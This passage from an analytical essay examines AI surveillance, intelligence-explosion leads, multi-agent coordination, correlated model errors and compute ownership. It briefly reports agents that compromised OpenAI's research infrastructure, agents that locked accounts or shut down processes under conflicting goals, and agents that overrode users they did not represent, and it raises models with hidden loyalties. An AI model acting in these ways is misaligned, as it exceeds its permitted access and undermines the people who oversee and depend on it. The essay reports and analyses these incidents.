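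The officials in Henan knew whom they wanted to stop and didn't have to predict anything, so the case is not really an example of the calibration dilemma. The codes let them restrict the movements of over a thousand people without sending police to anyone's door, which took very little intelligence, artificial or human. The scandal did hurt the officials, because it showed everyone that a red code might have nothing to do with covid.

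Protests against the covid controls spread to many cities that November, and people held up blank sheets of paper to avoid writing anything forbidden. On 7 December the government dropped most of its restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash": officials tighten controls until people rebel, then suddenly loosen them. The protests were probably only one cause of the reversal, because the virus was also spreading faster than lockdowns could contain it and the economy was suffering.

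The police detained some of the protesters afterwards. Anastasopoulos and Lian think AI is good at identifying a person the state already suspects, but far less reliable at picking unknown opponents out of millions of people.

### Facial recognition and protest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the most careful evidence on whether surveillance AI reduces protest. It combines records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts, according to *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* (Dizikes, 2023). Police forces bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest.

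The effect of police AI on protests is hard to measure because police buy AI where there is trouble, so places with more AI could have more protests even if the AI works. Some weather also makes protests more likely, and police can't control it, so Beraja and colleagues compared how strongly such weather affected unrest in places with more and less police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments.

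This is good evidence that facial recognition suppresses some protest, but the estimate is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, though it is stronger with some controls. The records of unrest come from news reports, which China censors. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for types of unrest that censors probably treat differently, which makes it less likely, though still possible, that censorship biased the estimate.

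Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. Unlike the Stasi, these forces apparently didn't need more people to watch more of the population.

Similarly, in city-level data from China, places with more facial-recognition capacity have fewer protests, while cameras alone have no reliable effect. Cameras do seem to discourage protests within about 200 metres, but there are signs that some of those protests move a little further away.

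*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless reports that the China Dissent Monitor, which records protests in China, has counted more incidents even as surveillance has deepened. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and polluted water. The increase doesn't contradict the facial-recognition findings, because there might have been even more protests without the AI. But it does show that one of the world's most advanced surveillance systems has not come close to ending protest.

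China's system also relies on neighbourhood committees and local police, who were watching people long before AI. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may therefore make more difference in countries that never had such networks and can now buy surveillance as a package. Ordinary, widely available language models can already sort texts by topic, map who knows whom and write software to connect surveillance tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes that state surveillance systems already use these capabilities.

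Iran is a more brutal example. After the protests of 2022, the government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women kept defying it. The cameras also did not deter millions of people from protesting in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government still needed gunmen, and according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived by using extreme violence, which may have killed more than thirty thousand people.

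All these findings concern systems far less capable than AGI. Facial recognition can identify a face in a crowd, but it can't read a year of someone's messages and judge what they are planning.

### False data and evasion

A central authority's data may also be false. Officials have a reason to hide unrest when their superiors demand stability, and to exaggerate it when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems overstate how well the systems work. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI may make this worse, because a risk score looks more objective than a local official's report even when both are based on the same false records.

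Soviet planners faced the same problem, but AGI could probably reduce it. A local official can falsify a report on factory output, but would find it much harder to falsify matching records of the factory's electricity use, its lorries' movements and its workers' phone locations. AI could constantly compare such records across the whole society. It could also monitor the officials themselves, though Chinese local governments' retreat from the Zero Trust system suggests that officials would resist.

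Citizens adapt as well. Protesters in Hong Kong hid from cameras behind umbrellas and masks and pointed lasers at the lenses. Others leave their phones at home or write in code. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. People start to avoid the words or movements that the police rely on, so a model trained on last month's behaviour becomes less useful.

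How much this protects people depends on how fast the model can learn. If retraining takes months, dissidents can stay ahead, but AGI might learn a new piece of slang after seeing it a few times. Evasion also has drawbacks. A code that the police can't read is hard for strangers to read too, which makes it a poor way to start a mass movement, and leaving a phone at home looks suspicious if hardly anybody else does it. The blank sheets of paper, by contrast, worked because everybody understood them, including the police, who then had to decide how many people to arrest for holding them.

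Surveillance may also become less effective over time. Surveys around two pilot projects in China suggest that people obeyed rules more when the surveillance was new, but that the effect faded as they got used to it.

Governments also want to know how discontented people are overall, and AI is much better suited to that than to finding ten dangerous individuals. If 30% of a city's people are angry with the government, a test that is right 99% of the time will give a figure of 30.4%. Mistakes about individuals hardly affect the estimate because discontent is common. Fear is a bigger source of error, because if people pretend to be loyal even in private messages, more data will only make the government more confident in the wrong answer.

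Evidence from China suggests that a government that knows more about its people may use that knowledge to repress opponents rather than to fix what people are angry about. Xu (2020) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance and found that local governments spent more on security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everybody else content.

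## Could a small lead in AI become lasting dominance?

Even a government that knew everything about its own people would have rivals abroad, and a company would have competitors. In the industrial era, such rivals caught up. Britain's lead in manufacturing lasted decades, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Some writers think AI would be different because it can help build better AI, so a country or company only a few months ahead might keep extending its lead.

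### Why industrial leads eroded

Copying an invention is usually much easier than making it. Britain's rivals didn't have to repeat its failed experiments. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes the same pattern in the twentieth century, when Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting existing technologies. Economists call this catch-up growth.

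Leading countries also usually grew only a percentage point or two a year faster than their rivals. That gave rivals decades to respond, and the leaders' own companies helped by selling them machines.

### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI improves AI. Better AI does more and better research, which produces still better AI. But discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so this loop doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. Progress speeds up only if each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before.

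Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the last, ten doublings take about four and a half years, and the tenth takes seven weeks. If each takes 20% more time than the last, ten doublings take 26 years, and the tenth takes just over five.

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, considers what an explosion would do to the gap between competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But if AI greatly sped up AI research, the same gap in months would become a much larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of 2^(L/D):

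| Time for capability to double | Value of a 3-month lead | Value of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

Cotra thinks that if a company is a few months ahead when AI matches people at AI research, there is a good chance it would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's. This would matter because people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix security flaws before attackers can exploit them. If one company's AI were far ahead, only that same AI could adequately defend against it, and the police and the army would depend on the company.

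The formula assumes that the lag in months stays the same, but the lag could shrink if followers copied the leader, or grow because the leader would have better AI doing its research. The formula also doesn't measure how much power the leader gains from its capability. A follower three months behind will have the leader's present capability in three months, so the leader has to use its advantage before then. Three months might be long enough to break into a rival's computers, but it is very little time to build factories or an army. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and could not turn that into lasting control.

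A small lead could become lasting dominance in two ways. The lead could keep growing, or the leader could use it to do something that followers couldn't reverse, such as disabling their data centres.

### Is AI research speeding up?

AI companies already use AI for much of their research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieved. People still chose the research priorities, and over the previous six months they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

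OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) provides a better measure of achievement. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs, with 79% success. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed at 75% of complex jobs involving the code that serves models to users.

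This unevenness limits how much the agents can speed up research as a whole. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Research then takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time, research would go only five times as fast. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, along with compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI.

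METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an outside estimate of the overall effect. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff inside the company for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

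If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lead now represents as much progress as a six-month lead used to. But a single doubling doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating, and readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is understandable, but it would also make it hard for the public to tell when an intelligence explosion had begun.

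### Choosing the right experiments

If compute is the bottleneck, one way around it is to waste less compute on uninformative experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI does this. 20 models and 24 human experts proposed experiments and interpreted the results for open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. There were eight problems in total. The same AI coding agent ran everyone's experiments, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. The study then compared how much chip time a model and the best human on each problem needed to reach the same score.

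The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best humans (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

The models' final scores, however, show no such acceleration, having doubled relative to the experts' scores about every 14.6 months throughout. So AI has become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the best result it can reach has improved at a steady pace. Cotra's argument depends heavily on which of the two matters more. A three-month lead gives a twofold advantage if the advantage grows with efficiency, but only about a 1.15-fold advantage if it grows with final scores.

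Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas and found none in 540 of the models' official submissions, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Most of the better submissions combined existing methods. The human experts' submissions contained no wholly new components either, which weakens this as evidence against AI. The problems may not have rewarded invention within 40 hours of chip time. They also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

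As an illustration, they put their three-month trend into an existing forecasting model. The probability that better choice of experiments alone could sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skill on small problems with quick feedback carries over to research with thousands of chips.

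Results from other 2026 tests are also mixed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, concludes from a new test's early results that AI cannot do so yet. The evidence supports a real speed-up in AI research with people still involved. One would expect this shortly before an intelligence explosion, but also if the remaining human tasks proved hard to automate.

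### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, which makes its economy a third the size of the rest of the world's. To reach nine tenths, its economy has to become nine times the size of the rest, so it must grow 27-fold relative to them. If it grows at a rate g and the others at a rate h, this takes

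t = ln 27 / ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)) years.

A leader growing 2% a year while others grow 1% would need about 335 years to become dominant, and no industrial leader kept its advantage nearly that long. If it grew 30% a year and others grew 3%, it would need about 14 years. China's economy grew about 10% a year for three decades, which was exceptional for a large country.

The 14-year figure assumes that nobody else learns to grow at 30%. If the others match the leader's growth rate after a while, its share stops rising but doesn't fall back:

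| Years before the others also grow 30% a year | Leader's share of world output from then on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 14 | 90% |

A lead of a few months would therefore change little in this way, but five years would be enough for the leader to produce half the world's output.

Forethought argues that half could be a tipping point. At present, a country can't quickly turn its output into more workers. If machines could do both intellectual and physical work, a country could spend its output on machines that produce more output, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. The argument therefore depends on capable robots as well as AGI.

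Forethought's equation for such growth is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output t years later, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times the country's output, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose one country has 60% of world output and begins by growing 3% a year. The rest of the world, with 40%, then begins at 2%. The leader's share is 69% after 20 years, 86% after 30 and 98% after 33. Shortly after that the equation gives infinite output, so it can describe only a period before growth runs into physical limits.

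The leader needs more than half of world output because other countries can trade with one another. If the United States, which produces about a quarter, tried to grow without trading with them, they could outgrow it. But Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

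Britain's rise took more than a century, and its share then fell as rivals caught up. This makes the British precedent less encouraging for a would-be AI leader than it first appears, because lasting dominance would require the leader to keep the share it gained.

### Physical bottlenecks

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips are produced across many countries, and the most advanced ones require machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A country that suddenly stopped trading would have to build such industries from scratch. Forethought imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere, and suggests that a leader might accept the loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster, since it would soon recover. That would be very risky for a government unsure how fast its economy could grow without imported chips.

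The bottleneck is even tighter for a company. In Forethought's example, an AI company has a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. If the company expects rivals to catch up in nine months, its capital would have to double every month, to $512 trillion, to overtake the rest of the world by then. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would give the company only about $1.7 trillion after nine months.

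According to a later note on the essay, this route is more plausible because the relevant AI would come after an intelligence explosion and might design much faster ways of building. Nobody knows how quickly such factories could reproduce themselves. Even superintelligent designers would have to mine ore, pour concrete and retest machines that failed the first time.

Forethought also suggests that a temporary lead in output might become permanent if the leading country claimed most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so the country could stay ahead even after others had caught up in technology. It is unclear whether the leader could take more than its share before other countries intervened. The idea also depends on cheap industry in space, which is much further from present technology than AGI is.

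### How closely rivals follow

The objection that Forethought finds most convincing is that rivals would copy the leader, which is how they have kept up so far. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, a published graph showed that letting the model think for longer improved its answers. This made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When a developer sells access to a model, rivals can also train their own models on its answers.

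Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, spread AI capability further. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that, by the end of 2025, the best ones able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. The best open-weight models of any size are Chinese and are now some months behind the frontier.

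The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has also been falling quickly, by about 13-fold a year according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and about $6 in two. The pace depends heavily on the test. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year.

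Falling costs make it hard to keep a monopoly on any fixed level of AI ability. If a model can run a factory or write good legal briefs today, thousands of organisations will probably be able to afford a similar one soon. But falling costs are much less help to a rival trying to match the frontier, because the leader can use the same savings to run more copies of a better model. Cheap AI therefore protects people best when the previous year's AI is good enough, for example for patching known software flaws, and worst in a direct contest with the newest systems.

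All of this evidence is also limited because it comes from a period when progress was slow enough that followers a year behind still had useful systems. If capability doubles yearly, a model a year behind is half as capable as the leader. If it doubles monthly, the same lag leaves it 1/4,096 as capable. The short lags of 2025 and 2026 are good evidence that followers can copy quickly at present rates of progress, but they don't refute Cotra's argument, because Cotra starts from the same short lags.

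Copying the leader might also get harder. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. Klaus Fuchs, for example, could pass atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union because he had worked on the bomb. But a thief who copied a model's parameters would get the AI researcher itself, not just notes on its work. To profit from its AI, the leader would also have to let customers use it, which might help rivals copy it.

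Compute spreads more slowly than ideas. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A follower that steals the leader's best model may not have enough chips to run many copies of it.

The leader may also have to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused a major kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, about a sixth of a three-month lead. A company that took such incidents seriously could lose its lead to one that didn't, which is one reason a close race is dangerous as well as reassuring.

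Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading, which would be difficult in a market economy. The most valuable use of American AI might be to direct workers in existing German factories. American companies would compete to sell that service, and the new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the government would have to forbid its own companies to make some of their most profitable sales. Forethought thinks such restrictions are most likely if a group that had seized power ordered them, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

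### Putting AI to use

A leader also has to put its AI to work, which may take much longer than inventing it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

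The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to competition between countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). In Ding's account, countries gained most from industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies, which required many ordinary engineers and mechanics. Germany led the United States in much of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and pulled ahead. Japan excelled at electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which spread computers more widely. If AI follows this pattern, the country with the best model may not gain the most from it.

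Events in 2026 tested some of these premises. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that there were many real-world intellectual tasks at which AI could far surpass people. Mathematics has turned out to be one, since AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Their claim that high test scores don't translate directly into useful work has held up better. In November, Epoch AI gave six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

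Within a few months, OpenAI's researchers went from doing more work than their AI agents to doing a third as much. These researchers are unusually keen and skilled users, so their experience is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital or a tax office would adopt AI. But an intelligence explosion would only need AI to spread through a few research organisations, where it has already spread fast.

Data from 2026 cannot settle whether the wider economic effects will take decades. Ding's theory is also untested for AGI, which might undermine its main premise that a country needs many engineers to adapt each new technology to local uses. AGI could do much of that adaptation itself, though it would still need people or robots to install the equipment.

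Slow adoption gives rivals time if the leader has to transform its whole economy before it can dominate them, as in the 14-year example. Rivals have much less time if the leader needs only a few uses of AI that a small staff could put into practice within three months, such as finding flaws in rivals' military networks.

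## What changes when copies of one system act everywhere at once?

A government or company with the best AI would still have to coordinate a large organisation. That was difficult throughout the industrial era because employers had to train people one at a time, employees had their own aims, and reports became less accurate as they passed up the hierarchy. Copies of a single AI system might avoid much of this difficulty, but they would also all make the same mistakes.

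### Ford's factory

Henry Ford went further than almost anyone in making workers interchangeable. In 1913, he introduced the moving assembly line at his plant in Highland Park, Michigan, splitting car assembly into tasks a newcomer could learn quickly. The time to assemble a chassis fell from about twelve and a half hours to about an hour and a half. In *The Ascendance Of Algorithmic Tyranny*, Törnberg and Uitermark describe how the factory became a model for bureaucracies, schools and governments, with citizens as the cogs.

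So many of Ford's workers quit that he had to hire more than 50,000 people in 1913 to keep about 14,000 jobs filled. In January 1914 he roughly doubled their pay to five dollars a day, and he sent investigators to their homes to check that they lived soberly enough to qualify. Far fewer quit after that. Ford had made training cheap, but he still had to pay people to stay and pay others to watch them.

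Control also weakens with each layer of management. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). If each manager supervises seven people, the sixth level below the boss has about 118,000 workers. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above wants, those workers carry out 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what the boss wants.

### Copying the workers

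In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that people underestimate AI workers because they focus on how clever each one will be and forget that companies can copy them. A company could train an excellent AI engineer once and then run a million copies. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. In Patel's main example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and all follow the same plan. They send what they learn back to a central model, so head office no longer depends on filtered reports.

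Changes would also spread quickly from the centre. Ford's foremen had to teach workers each new procedure, but a developer that updates a model changes every copy running the new version. If the copies at each of Williamson's six levels carried out 99% of what the level above wanted, the lowest level would carry out about 94% of what the boss wanted.

Patel also claims that such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, meaning that its workers would not pursue aims of their own. This is the least convincing part of the essay, because it assumes the alignment problem is solved. If training went slightly wrong, every copy would have the same wrong aim, and copies checking one another might not notice. Patel does expect the principal-agent problem to get worse between shareholders and AI managers, because the managers would know everything about the firm and the shareholders would know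 almost nothing.

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies exist because arranging everything through the market is expensive, so they grow when internal coordination gets cheaper. Patel therefore expects much larger firms, but not necessarily one that absorbs the whole economy. Even a very well-coordinated firm needs profits and losses to show whether its plans work. Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms will operate.

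### Ten thousand agents on one problem

AI agents can already coordinate on a large scale. In September 2026, about 10,000 of them took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Their combined hours equal about 440 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents sent 2.7 million messages, about three an hour each. During the project, OpenAI moved agents over from other problems, used AI to pass the best ideas between groups, and switched the agents to a newer version of their model. An industrial employer could not have retrained 10,000 specialists within a few days while they worked.

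OpenAI's staff still chose the problem and decided when to pool the groups' findings. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours without a researcher steering them. Dozens of agents working with a researcher had earlier taken 11 days. The larger team had a head start, because Anthropic gave it a list of intermediate steps and 47 results from the first proof.

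One lead agent assigned work to the other 999, far more than any human manager could supervise directly. With two such levels, there would be nearly a million agents. Even if each level carried out only 90% of what the level above wanted, the bottom level would still carry out 81% of what the boss wanted.

Mathematics is unusually well suited to collaboration among many agents. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so agents can build on one another's work without having to trust it. A ministry can't check a decision about which hospitals to close in this way.

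### Agents that get in each other's way

Agents have coordinated much less well in other settings. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle to treat each other as peers with separate goals.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested models from three developers on everyday tasks in which several simulated users shared something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and others overrode the requests of users they didn't represent. Appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped when agents shared a budget.

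*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's experiments, reports that most groups also struggled to combine facts that different agents held privately. The best reached the right answer about 85% of the time, still less often than a single agent with all the facts. When agents had conflicting goals, more capable ones sometimes locked accounts or shut down processes before working out what the conflict was.

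Even when its members' goals don't conflict, a team of agents may do little better than a single agent. *Global Coherence* (2026) reanalysed tests of six models on 28 tasks. Teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier passed 36.0% of the time, compared with 31.1% for one fully informed agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Better models may overcome some of these problems, but conflicts between users would remain because people want different things. A dictator's agents would all serve one person, who could appoint a leader and set the priorities. AGI would therefore probably loosen the coordination limit more for organisations with a single purpose than for a government that has to reconcile many people's wishes.

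### One developer, many institutions

Copies of one model can also work for unrelated organisations. If a bank, a tax office and an army all use the same model, its developer influences how much risk the model tolerates, which sources it relies on and when it refuses an instruction in all three. The customers can give their copies different instructions, but all the copies start from the same training.

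Institutions shared judgments before AI. Banks and regulators around the world, for example, relied on three American credit-rating agencies, which badly overrated many mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. But those agencies rated debt, while a general-purpose model could do that and also advise generals and assess tax returns.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated how shared judgments could affect job applicants. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model and the same job description, they would all reject the same 75%.

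Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm had one job to fill, sharing a model helped the successful applicants get jobs they preferred, because the same people received several offers and could choose. The firms did worse, since they were more likely to miss the best candidates.

Nobody in these simulations gained power by making the firms agree. To get banks and armies to act together for its own benefit, a developer would need something more, such as hidden loyalties in the model or the ability to switch it off. But a developer can shape many decisions without giving orders, and its customers may not notice because each sees only its own copy.

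### Second opinions

Institutions could buy AI systems from different developers, but this may give them less independence than they expect. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

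Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth, using the formula

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent models would have all been wrong on fewer than one.

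| Average correlation between errors | Worth of 9 opinions | Worth of 1,000 opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

People's errors are correlated too, but apparently less. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three well-known models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

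Part of the explanation could be that some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli controlled for difficulty and found that it explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All the models failed together on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models, though the 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems.

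Choosing models from different families helps, but not by much. Suppose two models each accept a fraction p of false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two models each err on 20% of questions, cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both err on the same question from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers that chance to 4.2%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different method of reading the models' judgments from their internal activity,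 that share rose slightly.

The evidence is weaker for questions without a right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave language models open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. Average scores between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ. Some extra similarity remained after they allowed for this, and 80.5% of the models' metaphors about time still involved a river. Neither study collected answers from people for comparison, and people might also mention rivers often.

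None of these studies examined real decisions by banks or governments. But they suggest that if a parliament used one company's model to check a ministry's use of another company's model, the check would be less independent than the parliament expected.

### When every copy fails

Shared mistakes can also hurt whoever relies on the copies. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. These were less than 1% of the world's Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

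Uniform systems can be more dangerous even if they fail no more often. Suppose a government has 1,000 offices, and each office's system has a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. If the systems are independent, about one office fails each day and the others can cover for it. If all the offices depend on one system, nothing goes wrong for almost three years on average, and then every office fails at once. The average number of office failures is the same, but a government can survive the first pattern much more easily. Törnberg and Uitermark describe a similar weakness in the uniform forests that industrial-era planners laid out in rows. These forests were prone to disease, pests and fire.

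CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so that a fault should appear on a few machines before it reaches the rest. A ruler could do the same with AI. This would catch faults that appear immediately, but not those that appear only in a rare situation, such as a coup or a war, which every copy might face on the same day. An enemy who found such a flaw could also wait until then to exploit it.

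This makes uniform AI a risky foundation for a dictatorship. In Moscow in 1991, the coup plotters lost control as separate units decided whether to obey them. A ruler whose army, police and ministries all ran on one model could lose control of all of them through a single flaw. The people would not necessarily benefit, since whoever exploited the flaw might take over the whole system intact. The ruler could reduce this risk by running several unrelated models, but would then have to get them to work together, and they might still share the same flaw.

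## What happens to a country's sovereignty when it relies on AI controlled elsewhere?

Most governments would have to get the AI for their armies and ministries from a foreign company, which must obey its own government. Sovereignty is a state's ability to make and enforce its own decisions without another's permission. No industrial-era state had it completely, since even Britain at its peak imported much of its food. AI would be a new kind of dependence only if its suppliers could do something that suppliers of grain, guns or telegraph cables could not.

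### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The other four mainly buy from Nvidia.

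Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most companies that build frontier models do not own the chips they use. They rent them, often from competitors.

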